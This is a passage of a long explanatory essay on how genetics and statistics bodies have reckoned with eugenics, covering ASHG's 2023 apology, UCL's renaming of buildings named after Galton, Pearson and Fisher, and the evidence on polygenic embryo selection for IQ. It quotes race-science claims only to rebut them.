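A contractor searched publications for examples of injustice and progress in human genetics, and a panel of 13 geneticists, historians and other scholars met four times to discuss the findings. The society's members could also comment. The review covered 1948 to 2021, mostly in the United States, and the board accepted in advance that it could not be exhaustive. It excluded injustices that began abroad, which may be why the report mentions the 1999 statement without the Chinese dispute. The researchers found sources by following references from one work to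 another. Their search plan included the leaders' correspondence and Muller's papers as possible sources, but neither is in their later list of the resources they used. That list includes journal articles, presidential addresses, books and blog posts. The Social Issues Committee's minutes are also missing from it, though the National Library of Medicine has some of them.

They found no activity or position through which the society itself had directly furthered the eugenics movement, but they also found no firm stand against admitting people who promoted eugenics. Their main findings concerned the early leaders' record and the society's silence in the 1960s and 1970s.

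When the report came out on 24 January 2023, ASHG (2023) apologised for leaders who had promoted eugenic ideals and for its own "reticence and silence" when it could have refuted misuses of genetics. The second apology is more unusual, because the society took responsibility for failing to speak out. In Smithsonian magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*, the historian Erik Peterson called the report "a great first step" and hoped the society would press universities to teach this history to genetics students.

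Resta and the historian Diane Paul welcomed the admission but found the history poor. They disputed the report's claim that support for eugenics collapsed after the war because the public learned of Nazi crimes, citing post-war sterilisations and proposals for controlling reproduction. The report's account of North Carolina contains evidence against this claim. Resta and Paul also pointed out that the report lists abortion among the eugenicists' methods, although the American Eugenics Society's 1926 catechism called abortion murder.

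Their sharpest complaint was about Muller, the society's first president. The report quotes his attacks on racist and class-based eugenics but leaves out the insemination scheme, the 3 per cent and his support for sterilising "imbeciles". The board had warned that the report would be selective, which could excuse a missing episode but not presenting Muller only as a critic. He was both a eugenicist and a critic of eugenics, as were many of his colleagues.

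Resta and Paul also asked why the society had taken so long, since historians had documented its links with eugenics for more than 30 years in books that were easy to find. The report does not address the question, though it cites a 1997 article by Paul as one of its sources for the nine presidents.

### What became of the promises

In 2023 the society promised to publish the report in its journal, bring equity into its scientific and training programmes, argue for diversity in research, make its leadership more diverse, suspend the use of individuals' names for its awards, and give diversity, equity and inclusion more weight in its next strategic plan.

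The society kept its first promise within weeks by publishing the report, *Facing Our History* (Jackson, Turner and colleagues, 2023), in its journal. It went beyond its promise on awards. The suspension was to last until a review had checked each name for links to eugenics or other harms, but that spring the board replaced all the personal names with descriptive ones. The William Allan Award became the Lifetime Achievement Award, and the Curt Stern Award the Scientific Achievement Award. ASHG (2023) explained that descriptive names would convey the society's values more clearly, but did not mention eugenics or say what the board had concluded about Allan. Past winners may still use the old names.

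The promises about diversity are harder to judge because the society set no targets. At first it did what it had said. ASHG's *Strategic Plan 2023* (2023) listed "Cultivate Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" as one of four goals. According to ASHG's *Board Roundup* (2024), the board made its diversity task force a permanent committee in November 2024 and approved a plan that included acknowledging historical inequities linked to genetics.

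The society changed its wording in 2025. Donald Trump returned to the presidency that January and ordered federal agencies to end diversity programmes and to press grant recipients to do the same. Many of the society's members depend on federal grants, and the society was fighting a proposed 38 per cent cut to the National Institutes of Health. In May its board approved a "Commitment to Serve All People" (ASHG, 2025), which mentions fairness, inclusion and varied perspectives but not diversity or equity. By September the society had renamed its diversity goal "Build Community for All" in its *Strategic Plan* (ASHG, 2025), and it still used that name in July 2026. The society did not explain the change in these documents, but political pressure is the most likely reason.

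Some of the work continued under the new wording. The Human Genetics Scholars programme, which the society had set up for young researchers from underrepresented backgrounds, continued with a cohort for 2024 to 2026, but ASHG's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) described its purpose as a "talented and prepared workforce". The plans of 2023 and 2025 both commit the society to "speak out against the use of human genetics to cause harm", the promise that most directly addresses its silence in the 1960s.

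## The removal of Fisher's, Galton's and Pearson's names

In January 2018 *London Student*, a student newspaper, revealed that a private gathering called the London Conference on Intelligence had been meeting at UCL. The magazine Prospect quotes the newspaper as writing that the event had "hosted white supremacist academics closely associated with the American alt-right". The conference had met in the Pearson Building three times between 2014 and 2017, and another meeting was due in 2018. One talk was titled "Eugenics, a case for it as the lesser of evils". Another speaker argued that male hormone levels explain which parts of the world win Nobel prizes in science.

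James Thompson, an honorary lecturer in psychology, had reserved the rooms with the university's ordinary booking form. According to *Long-awaited UCL Eugenics Inquiry results released*, an article in the student magazine Pi Media, the form asked whether the speaker or topic was likely to be controversial, and ticking the box would have brought closer scrutiny. Thompson left it unticked all three times. UCL said that it had neither approved nor endorsed the conferences, and it later withdrew his honorary title. The check relied on organisers to report themselves, so it could not catch an organiser who saw nothing controversial in his subject or who preferred to avoid questions.

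UCL finished an internal investigation of the conference in 2018 but did not publish it until 28 February 2020, with most names blacked out. By then a larger inquiry had reported on the university's whole history with eugenics.

### The inquiry at UCL

Contested Histories' *UCL Eugenics Investigation*, a case study of the dispute, records that in October 2014 the UCL historian Joe Cain asked the university to rename its Galton Lecture Theatre. UCL set up a small committee, but the proposal lapsed after the chair left for another job. Nathaniel Adam Tobias Coleman, also at UCL, called for a full inquiry that year but thought changing names would only help to hide colonialism. Subhadra Das, a curator of UCL's collections, feared that without Galton's name on the lecture theatre there would be "nothing to talk about".

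After the conference came to light, UCL's provost, Michael Arthur, appointed an inquiry, which ran from late 2018 to February 2020. Iyiola Solanke, a law professor at the University of Leeds, chaired it. Arthur asked the inquiry to examine UCL's historical role in eugenics, how the university now taught the subject, and how it still benefited from money linked to eugenics.

The inquiry surveyed people inside and outside UCL. Most respondents from the public wanted the university to apologise. Respondents from UCL were divided, and many thought its involvement in eugenics should be seen in the context of its time. Most respondents wanted the names of prominent eugenicists off the buildings but did not think this would be enough, and most wanted every UCL graduate to know the history. Only about 1,200 people replied, although UCL has some 50,000 staff and students and 200,000 former students,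 so the answers may mostly reflect the views of people who felt strongly about the issue.

Solanke's report recommended a public apology, new names for buildings and prizes, and scholarships funded from Galton's bequest. She based the case for new names on stigma, arguing that honouring eugenicists seemed to condone their work and made UCL unwelcoming to students from the groups they had targeted. It would be hard to measure how much a lecture theatre's name adds to a student's difficulties, but UCL could decide whom to honour without measuring it.

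Ten of the inquiry's 16 members would not sign the report. Some news reports put the number at nine, but ten people signed the rival document, Bressey, Cain and colleagues' *MORE Group Recommendations*. The ten included Das and Tom Fearn, a professor of statistics. Both documents supported an apology and new names. The dissenters also wanted a permanent exhibition, signs explaining why each name had been removed, and a plan from every department for examining its own part in the history.

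Cain (2020), in *Review of UCL Eugenics Inquiry*, explained why he had refused to sign the report. He wrote that the chair had never put it to a vote and that its history was poor. In his view, it concentrated on racism against Black and Asian people, although most eugenic research at UCL had targeted poor European migrants, Jews and disabled people. He also thought it blamed Galton too much and so treated Fisher too leniently, and that it ignored Penrose and other critics of eugenics at UCL. He objected that the inquiry had not investigated the conference or UCL's teaching, but he thought the passages on stigma were "essential reading".

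Cain had good grounds for his complaint about emphasis. Pearson's laboratory studied Jewish immigrant children, and Fisher's campaign concerned people classed as mentally deficient. Galton did rank Africans far below Europeans, so racism against Black people belonged in the report. But a reader who learned only about that racism would not understand what the laboratory did.

Solanke replied that the two sets of recommendations largely overlapped and that UCL would carry them out, according to Research Professional News' *Division among UCL eugenics inquiry as official report condemned for failing university*. She had left out the conference because UCL had already investigated it, and the author of that investigation sat on her committee. But that investigation mainly covered how the event got past the university's checks. Nobody had asked why a UCL lecturer wanted to revive eugenics there,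 or whether colleagues knew.

Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists* (2020) reported that Arthur accepted the report in principle on the day it came out. In June 2020 UCL announced that it had removed Galton's and Pearson's names from its buildings and classrooms. Fisher's name was removed from a research centre the same year. Cain's *What's Wrong With Fisher?* quotes the department's explanation that Fisher had supported eugenics "long after it had become an outmoded concept". In January 2021 UCL formally apologised for its part in the history of eugenics.

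### The Fisher lecture

In 1963 the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), which represents five North American societies, established the R. A. Fisher Award and Lectureship, one of the highest honours in statistics. On 4 June 2020, ten days after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, the statistician Miles Ott started a petition titled *Rename The Fisher Lecture After David Blackwell*. Ott cited Fisher's eugenics and his objections to UNESCO's statement on race, and wrote, "By honoring Fisher we dishonor the entire field of Statistics."

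Ott wanted to name the award after David Blackwell, the first African American elected to the National Academy of Sciences. Blackwell had given the Fisher lecture in 1986, titled "Likelihood and sufficiency" after two ideas that Fisher had introduced.

More than 8,000 people signed, and COPSS (2020) retired the award, "effective immediately", before the end of June. It did not rename the award after Blackwell. Kathryn Roeder, whom COPSS had already chosen as that year's Fisher lecturer, received the COPSS Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship instead. The committee said it was acting to make the profession fairer and more inclusive. It acknowledged Fisher's "fundamental contributions", accepted that some statisticians would disagree, and noted that others had asked for more time to deliberate.

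More time to decide would probably not have turned up much about Fisher. Andrew Gelman remarked in *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* that Fisher's support for racism and eugenics had never been a secret. But more time might have produced a standard. COPSS removed the name first and promised to write naming guidelines afterwards, so nobody could say what rule Fisher had broken or whether other people honored by the field had broken it too.

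The guidelines were one of three promises COPSS made. It said it would set up a committee of experts and members to write them and to suggest ways of making the profession more diverse. It would also ask the organisers of that summer's Joint Statistical Meetings, the field's main North American conference, for a special session on Fisher and the role of statistics in eugenics, and would keep a recording on its website. Finally, it would create a public repository of teaching material on the same history.

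It is unclear what became of the session, the guidelines or the repository. COPSS still gives the award, and Larry Wasserman of Carnegie Mellon University was the lecturer for 2026. The COPSS description of the award mentions that the name changed in 2020, but it doesn't give a reason or refer to any of the three. The list of winners keeps the titles of past lectures, including Bradley Efron's "R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century" from 1996.

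### A prize, a window and a statement

Also in June 2020, the Society for the Study of Evolution, an American body, renamed its R. A. Fisher Prize the Presidents' Award. It had given the prize since 2006 for the best paper in its journal to come from a doctoral dissertation. The society credited Fisher with foundational work but said he had been "highly influential in promoting eugenic policies". It also regretted that authors of colour might have stayed away from the prize because of its name, though it gave no evidence that any had.

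In March 2021 ten of the society's past presidents and vice-presidents objected to the renaming. One of them, the biologist Jerry Coyne, posted their letter on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Evolution society renames Fisher Prize* (2021). They argued that Fisher had not been highly influential, since Britain never adopted the measures he wanted, and that he had never advocated compulsory sterilisation of the kind carried out in the United States and Germany. He had encouraged statistics in India, and his few doctoral students included the Indian statistician C. R. Rao and the Ghanaian geneticist Ebenezer Laing.

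They also asked why the society had singled out Fisher. It had awards named after Theodosius Dobzhansky, who signed the Geneticists' Manifesto, T. H. Huxley, who believed that Black people were inferior, and W. D. Hamilton, who had expressed support for infanticide as a way to limit harmful mutations. The ten wanted the society to say how far views that are now repugnant should count against a person's science, not to remove those names.

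The society rejected the objections. Coyne quotes one line of its private reply, that naming an award after someone "honors all that person's dimensions". By that rule the society should also have removed Dobzhansky's, Huxley's and Hamilton's names, and few scientists born before 1900 could have a prize named after them.

At Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, where Fisher had been a student and a fellow, the dispute was about a stained-glass window in the dining hall. It showed a Latin square, a grid of colours in which each colour appears once in every row and column. Fisher used this layout in field trials so that if one side of a field was more fertile than the other, every treatment would benefit equally. A petition, *Remove the window in honour of R. A. Fisher*, gathered 1,472 supporters. It objected to Fisher's "endorsements of colonialism, white supremacy and eugenics" (quoted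 in Prosocial World, 2021). The college council decided in June 2020 to take the window down.

The students objected to the window because the college had put it up to honour Fisher, though nothing in it referred to eugenics. Discussion of his work continued at the college, which was the venue for a conference called "Fisher in the 21st Century" in April 2022. His defenders circulated History Reclaimed's *Statement on Sir Ronald A. Fisher* (2022) there. The statement called it a sensitive matter to meet at the college less than two years after it had "publicly dishonoured him".

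Fisher helped to found the International Biometric Society in 1947 and was its first president. The *IBS statement on R.A. Fisher* says the society still values his contributions to biometry but rejects his "support of eugenics and race distinctions". The statement also repeats a claim by the Fisher Memorial Trust that his views changed as evidence against eugenics appeared. His 1948 letter in support of Verschuer and his comments on UNESCO's text on race offer little evidence for that claim.

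### The argument over honours

The fullest case for keeping the honours appeared in *Heredity*, a journal of Britain's Genetics Society that Fisher co-founded in 1947. Bodmer and colleagues (2021) reviewed his science and his views on eugenics and race, and concluded that his eugenic ideas "do not outweigh his enormous contributions to science". They thought it more important to learn from the history, so as to attack racial bias more effectively, than to dishonour him. Coyne welcomed the article in *Assessing Ronald Fisher* (2021), on his website Why Evolution Is True. Critics called the article a defence of Fisher's eugenics.

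Bodmer and colleagues asked whether the good in a whole life outweighed the bad. Deborah Ashby, who led the Royal Statistical Society, had made a related point about Galton in a letter to the UCL inquiry. She opposed "blanket condemnation of the whole man", arguing that almost everyone a century ago held views on race, gender and sexuality that would now seem abhorrent. This is a fair defence of a scientist who shared the prejudices of the time, but a weaker one of Galton, who started the eugenics movement.

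In 2016, a committee at Yale University proposed a different test, based on a person's "principal legacies", the lasting effects for which people remember them. Contested Histories applies this test to UCL. Eugenics is clearly one of Galton's principal legacies. Pearson is a harder case, because he is remembered for the chi-squared test but also built the laboratory that made eugenics an academic subject. Fisher would probably pass, since most scientists who know of him do so through statistics or evolutionary theory.

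Fisher did not separate his science from his eugenics as cleanly as the test does. The Eugenics Society used his standing as a statistician in its campaigns, and his main book on evolution ends with a discussion of eugenics. A professional body could therefore remove his name without holding that an award honours every side of a person. It could adopt the narrower rule that it will not honour anyone who used the authority of its science to argue for restricting other people's lives. It would then have to apply that rule to Muller and several others, who would also fail it.

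In February 2021, weeks after the Bodmer article came out, the Genetics Society and the editors of *Heredity* asked three historians of science and a geneticist for an independent account of the society's links with eugenics. Aylward and colleagues published the resulting article in *Heredity* on 20 April 2026. They observe that historians had published detailed work on Fisher's eugenics for decades, though Bodmer and colleagues' references don't reflect this work.

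The ten evolutionary biologists cited Fisher's departure from the Eugenics Society in 1941 as evidence that he did not keep supporting eugenics after others gave it up. But Aylward and colleagues find that he left the society's council partly because he thought it was yielding too much to egalitarian critics, and that his silence afterwards "hardly reflected a softening of his views". The biologists were right that Britain never enacted his proposals, but he gave the campaign much of its scientific authority.

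Aylward and colleagues don't argue for or against removing Fisher's name. They call removals symbolic and want careful history alongside them. They also think Fisher's standing as a scientist is "rightful", and that his example is instructive because it disproves the comfortable belief that only cranks and third-rate scientists supported eugenics. Statistics students would miss that lesson if they never heard of Fisher or heard only praise of him.

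They conclude by arguing that genetics is now a secure profession, and that using the society's platform against hateful misuse of the science "is now not only a possibility, but a responsibility". The society had kept silent about Nazi race doctrine in 1934, when Haldane feared a split. As a recent reason to speak out, they cite a gunman in Buffalo, New York, who justified racist murders in 2022 with misreadings of published genetics research.

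Coyne holds nearly the opposite view of what a society is for. He wrote that the evolution society should promote the study of evolution and leave political and moral statements to members speaking for themselves, as Bateson and Haldane had thought geneticists should. Both views allow a genetics society to correct a misreported finding in genetics, because it can do so without taking a political side. Richardson had asked for this kind of correction in his letter about blood percentages. The views conflict over whether a society should condemn a policy or a person. The Genetics Society commissioned the article, but the conclusion belongs to its authors and does not oblige the society to speak in any particular case.

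### Teaching, research and rules after 2020

The clearest results are in historical research. Arthur paid for a two-year project on eugenics at UCL, which Cain directed. In *Legacies of Eugenics*, Cain reports that he and the historian Maria Kiladi published new research and helped to put the Eugenics Laboratory's often obscure publications online. The article in *Heredity*, which Kiladi co-wrote, came directly out of the quarrel over Fisher. *Public engagement with eugenics in the academy* (Challis, Bhullar and Turda, 2026) describes exhibitions and events at UCL, the London School of Economics and professional bodies for psychiatry and psychology. Historians had begun much of this work before 2020, but the inquiry and the disputes brought it money and readers.

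UCL also changed some of its teaching. Cain's project created an undergraduate module on eugenics in science and culture. In September 2022 the university began an education project to help staff in every subject teach the history. Its academic lead, Helen Knowler, introduced it to statisticians in *Teaching 'difficult knowledge'* (UCL Department of Statistical Science, 2023). She pointed to the plaque marking the removal of the names and to a podcast on statistics and eugenics that Fearn had already made. *UCL Eugenics Legacy Education Project report 2025* (Knowler and Wright, 2025) lists consultations with staff and students, guidance for lecturers and teaching resources, and describes silence and inaction as forms of "disrepair".

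These activities do not show how many courses now include the history or what students learn from it. Nobody can make a before-and-after comparison at UCL, because the inquiry did not gather systematic information on teaching. Cain complained that it had not asked departments to report on themselves, searched the module databases or asked students what their courses covered.

Removing the names changed no statistical method and set no limits on what researchers may study or whom they may work for. The evolution society approved measures to include more people from historically excluded groups, and COPSS expects winners of its award to meet high standards of professional and personal conduct. Neither deals with a statistician whose calculations help an authority confine or sterilise people.

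Cain thought UCL should have looked harder at how a eugenics laboratory had been able to grow there. He blamed managers having too much discretionary money, colleagues deferring to them, and lax oversight by people who were much alike. He added that UCL had struggled with some of the same practices in recent years. His project advised the university's executives when they vetted new proposals, but it ended in 2022.

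## Polygenic scores after the apologies

A couple in the United States with several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can now pay a company to rank the embryos by predicted IQ. Galton would have welcomed such a ranking. The companies base their predictions on the work of academic geneticists, whose societies were apologising for eugenics in the same years, so this market is a good place to see what the apologies changed.

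### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score adds up many small genetic associations to predict a trait in one person. Researchers begin with the DNA of a large number of people, sometimes more than a million, and look at places where people commonly differ by a single letter. Everyone has zero, one or two copies of a given variant. For each variant, researchers estimate how much the trait rises on average with each extra copy, which is usually a tiny amount. The score is then:

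score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies a person has of each variant and b is its estimated effect. This is the model of Fisher's 1918 paper, except that researchers can now estimate the effects from DNA.

Researchers judge a polygenic score by how much of a trait's variance it explains among people who were not in the original study. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* gives the best earlier results as 11 per cent for cognitive ability, 14 per cent for years of schooling and 18 per cent for school achievement. Herasight, a company that screens embryos, has since reported a higher figure for cognitive ability. According to its paper *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, its score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance on a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a research collection of DNA and health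 data from half a million British volunteers.

Some of that accuracy does not come from the person's own genes. If a variant slightly raises parents' earnings, children who inherit it also tend to grow up in richer homes, so in a study of unrelated people the variant's estimated effect will include the effect of the home. Pearson's 1904 study of siblings had the same problem. Geneticists can now avoid it by comparing siblings' DNA, because siblings share a home and each inherits one of a parent's two copies at random.

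*What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) notes that most studies still compare unrelated people. Predictions can be much weaker when siblings are compared instead. According to UC Davis, a score for education explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans and about 5 per cent among siblings. The drop is smaller for Herasight's score for cognitive ability. A score one standard deviation higher goes with a test result 0.41 standard deviations higher among unrelated people and 0.36 higher among siblings. Most behavioural traits are much harder to predict. *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics* (Straub, Harerimana and colleagues) cites the largest family-based study so far, in which scores explained a median of 0.1 per cent of the variance.

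Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study's participants, most of whom were European. Many of the variants in a score are markers, which have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a variant that does. Which markers go with which variants depends on a population's history, so a marker that improves prediction in Britain may be of little use in West Africa. Schools, diets and incomes differ too. Straub and colleagues report that even scores for common diseases lose more than half their predictive power in African-ancestry populations. Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* quotes the abstract of a 2026 Herasight paper, which puts the effect that remains in African Americans at 66 per cent. The variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so it would fall to about 44 per cent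 of its former level, which is consistent with the finding for diseases.

### What choosing an embryo can gain

Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, sets out the calculation in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Embryos from the same couple are siblings, and siblings' scores have only half the variance of scores in the whole population. Let R² be the share of the trait's variance that the score explains once family effects are out of the way, and let E(n) be how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one should gain:

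gain = E(n) × √(R²/2) × 15

E is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With five embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, about what Gusev gives for the IQ scores of 2022, the gain is 1.16 × 0.158 × 15, or 2.8 points. Newer estimates make it larger:

| Estimate | R² | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 2022 | 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
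| Herasight, as measured in siblings | 13% | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Gusev's upper limit, from a 2022 sibling study | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Herasight, corrected for unreliable tests | 20% | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |

The figure in the last row exceeds Gusev's limit because Herasight adjusted for noise in the short tests that volunteers took. The adjustment is legitimate if Herasight estimated that noise correctly. A full IQ test is more reliable than a short one, so the true figure for IQ is probably closer to the last row than to the second.

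In the autumn of 2026 a New York company, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a much larger number. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives it as 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. A couple who skipped the test would expect an average embryo, so their expected loss is half that, about 7 points, and even this depends on assumptions close to those in the last row of the table. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points.

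Real couples would gain less, because many transferred embryos do not lead to a birth. If half of them do, and a couple with five embryos transfers them in order of score until one succeeds, the expected gain on Herasight's measured figure drops from 4.4 points to about 2.5. It would be lower still for an African American couple. The ranking of any two embryos is also unreliable. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the embryo with the higher score would become the child with the higher IQ about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Gusev points out that when one person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

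Disease scores can look much more effective than this when people define a disease by a cutoff on a continuous scale. In Gusev's example, choosing among ten embryos lowers a child's expected body mass index by about one point. If obesity means an index above 40, moving someone from 41 to 40 counts as preventing a case, and the couple can hear that they have cut the risk by almost 45 per cent. The child's health would hardly differ. Fisher's 17 per cent also made a modest effect look large, though by different arithmetic. For cancer, which a person either has or does not have, the reduction in risk could be real.

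### What companies sell and what the societies say

Nucleus charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to score up to 20 embryos. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that the company claims to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes a sample report that lists "IQ: +2 points" between eye colour and body mass index. Herasight's service may cost much more, judging by the title of a radio programme about it, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026).

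Professional bodies had been warning against polygenic embryo screening for years. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics published the *ISPG Ethics Advisory on Embryo Screening* (Davis, Sabatello and colleagues, 2021). In 2022 its co-author Lea Davis argued that scientists whose basic research the companies use "have an obligation" to join the debate (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *Embryo screening for mental illness questioned*, 2022). The same year, Maurizio Genuardi, president of the European Society of Human Genetics, said that the method "cannot be used" at this stage (Genetic Literacy Project, *'Unproven and unethical'*, 2022). The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) approved its own statement in November 2023. In December 2025 committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), whose members include the doctors who run fertility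 clinics, concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now.

Nucleus answers that its service rests on "validated, peer-reviewed research" and that clinics in the United States and abroad already use it. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. The watchdog objected to the accuracy claim, and the company remained free to sell the ranking.

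Most of the societies' objections are about evidence too. Genuardi called the field "highly promising" in the same statement in which he said nobody should use it yet. Such an objection weakens as scores improve, and they have improved a good deal since 2022. ASHG's board objected to coercion in its formal 1999 statement on eugenics, titled "Eugenics and the Misuse of Genetic Information to Restrict Reproductive Freedom" according to Lewis in *Genetics society offers thoughts for future*. Neither objection would apply to an accurate IQ ranking of embryos that parents chose to buy. A society would need another reason to oppose it, and Ishii (2026) gives some in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*. He expects false hopes, stigma attached to traits, and children whose parents treat them as products. He wants policymakers to consider a ban, with a possible exception later for serious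 diseases that begin late in life.

### Parental choice and pressure

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, rejects the comparison with eugenics. Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* quotes him explaining that "best" means using science to reduce disease risk. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls Nucleus and its rivals "new eugenics companies".

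There is a good case for Sadeghi's side. No court or superintendent makes the decision, and nobody loses the ability to have children. A couple with five embryos who want one child have to choose somehow, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, doctors used to pick whichever embryo looked healthiest. Parents who have schizophrenia may want to spare a child the same illness, and it is hard to tell them they should not. Many people would go further, and over half of the 1,467 Americans surveyed in Awad, Colombatto and colleagues' *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* supported testing embryos for such traits. The people who ask for the ranking are the ones who act on it, so the classification is not coercive.

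Critics reply that people can be pressured without state involvement. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, observes that an advertisement reading "Have your best baby" makes parents who decline look irresponsible. He quotes a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* arguing that polygenic embryo testing (PGT-P) brings new stigma and will widen inequality whether or not it works, and that "leaving PGT-P to the market is not a neutral policy choice". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, describes the pressure as a competition among parents that now starts before birth.

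It is uncertain how strong that pressure is. The critics cite advertisements, which show what companies want parents to feel. Straub and colleagues know of no well-documented case in which anyone has used a polygenic score to discriminate. They think insurers and employers might, and both discriminated against people with sickle cell trait in the 1970s. The inequality is easier to establish, because the service costs thousands of dollars on top of IVF, so it will reach mainly people with money, and it works best for people of European ancestry.

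Embryo selection could still be eugenics without coercion, since much of positive eugenics was persuasion. The aim matters more. A couple who want a healthy child are not trying to improve a population, but the companies sometimes advertise their products as a way to do so. Komando quotes the Nucleus founder's pitch for the IQ ranking: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too." Pete Shanks, in a Center for Genetics and Society (2025) newsletter, writes that such firms would almost certainly disavow racial hierarchies, but that they present embryo selection as a good investment for families and the nation, as early eugenicists did with "better babies".

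Embryo selection would do very little at present to raise the IQ of a whole population. About 2 in 100 American babies are born through IVF. If every one of them came from the top-scoring of five embryos and gained the full 4.4 points, the average IQ of a generation would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

### Genetic data and race science

Other people use the same scores to compare races. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how this happened with an ancient DNA study by Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues. The study found that variants associated with cognitive test results in living people had become more common in West Eurasia over ten thousand years. Nine days after its first version appeared online, the race-science writer Emil Kirkegaard concluded that "the hunter-gatherers were apparently much duller than the farmers". The researchers had added up variants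 whose effects were estimated in people who went to modern schools and sat modern tests, and had not measured any hunter-gatherer's ability.

Average scores for whole groups are especially unreliable because small errors accumulate. Suppose a study overrates 1,000 variants by a twentieth of an IQ point per copy because they are slightly more common in richer places. If each variant is also 10 percentage points more common in group A than in group B, the average member of A has 200 more copies, since everyone has two chances to carry each variant. The error alone then produces a 10-point gap between the groups. Comparing siblings avoids much of this error, but siblings belong to the same population, so the method cannot be used to compare populations. The Institute for Behavioral Genetics (2023) at the University of Colorado warns against using heritability within a group to explain differences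 between groups, as Jensen did.

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. According to a study quoted by Straub and colleagues, he "foregrounded genetic studies and figures" in his manifesto to argue that genes cause racial differences in intelligence and crime. Five days later, members of the Institute for Behavioral Genetics issued the *IBG Statement in Response to the Buffalo Shooting* (2022), which condemned the misuse of their research and listed their own responsibilities, beginning with knowing the history. An earlier statement from the American Society of Human Genetics, *Denouncing the Misuse of Genetics*, rejected any use of genetics to rank populations. An expert report summarised by Lab Manager recommended that researchers not compare racial groups on sensitive traits without a compelling justification.

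Race-science writers and embryo companies also take an interest in each other. While investigating a network of "race research" activists in 2024, the British anti-racist organisation Hope not Hate exposed Heliospect Genomics, a start-up that planned to help wealthy couples choose their "most intelligent" embryos, according to Biopolitical Times' *Sociogenomics and Polygenic Scores* (2025). Kirkegaard welcomed Herasight's score in Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*. His approval isn't evidence that the company shares his views, but it shows that people who want to rank races are drawn to scores designed for ranking embryos.

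Institutions that hold genetic data can penalize misuse as well as condemn it, because researchers must accept their terms to get the data. In 2019 Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, published a paper with Kirkegaard and others arguing that genetic ancestry helps explain differences in cognitive ability between racial groups. He had obtained data on young people in Philadelphia from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency later found that he had broken its terms and barred him from its genetic database for ten years. The university dismissed him in 2022.

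That sanction works only on people who need permission, and Herasight reports that a score built from publicly available results gave similar findings to its own. Data can also leak, and *Rare disease genomics and justice* mentions the unauthorised release of participants' data from research biobanks. The terms do not necessarily exclude embryo selection either. UK Biobank lists the Herasight paper, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), among the publications from its data. Volunteers usually give broad consent to research, but Straub and colleagues doubt that they expect studies of traits such as income or personality.

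### The newest statements and who can enforce them

In May 2025 the geneticist Genevieve Wojcik published *Eugenics is on the rise again: human geneticists must take a stand* in *Nature*. The Behavior Genetics Association issued a statement the next month. In 2026, Straub and colleagues, who are early in their careers, wrote in the published version of *Early-career-researcher-led best practices for social science and behavioural genetics* that their research community's response to embryo selection for IQ "remains muted". They ask for shared standards and better training. They also want clearer guidance from scientific societies on polygenic scores, according to the University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices*.

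*Professional bodies* (Newman, 2026), a paper from the International Federation of Human Genetics Societies, explains why such guidance has little force. In some professions, such as medicine, regulators control who may use a title and practise, whereas genetics societies are independent membership organisations that coordinate a profession and represent its interests. Newman wants them to be a trusted source of evidence for the public and governments, but admits that it is hard to know when to join a debate, especially for leaders who volunteer on top of their jobs. He does not discuss eugenics, embryo selection or penalties for members.

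A society could expel a member, refuse a company's sponsorship or turn down its talks. None of these would stop a company from using published results, and its staff need not belong to any society. ASRM is better placed to intervene, since a clinic has to hand over an embryo's DNA data before anyone can score it, but doctors are free to ignore its committees' advice. The societies spoke out on embryo selection earlier than ASHG had on Shockley or Jensen, but the companies kept selling it.

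Governments, unlike the societies, can ban polygenic embryo selection. Britain, Germany and France have done so, though with loopholes, while the United States leaves it to the market, according to Live Science (2026). Ball thinks it is unclear whether the British rules would stop parents who had their embryos scored abroad from insisting on the one they wanted.

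## Machine learning that infers character from faces

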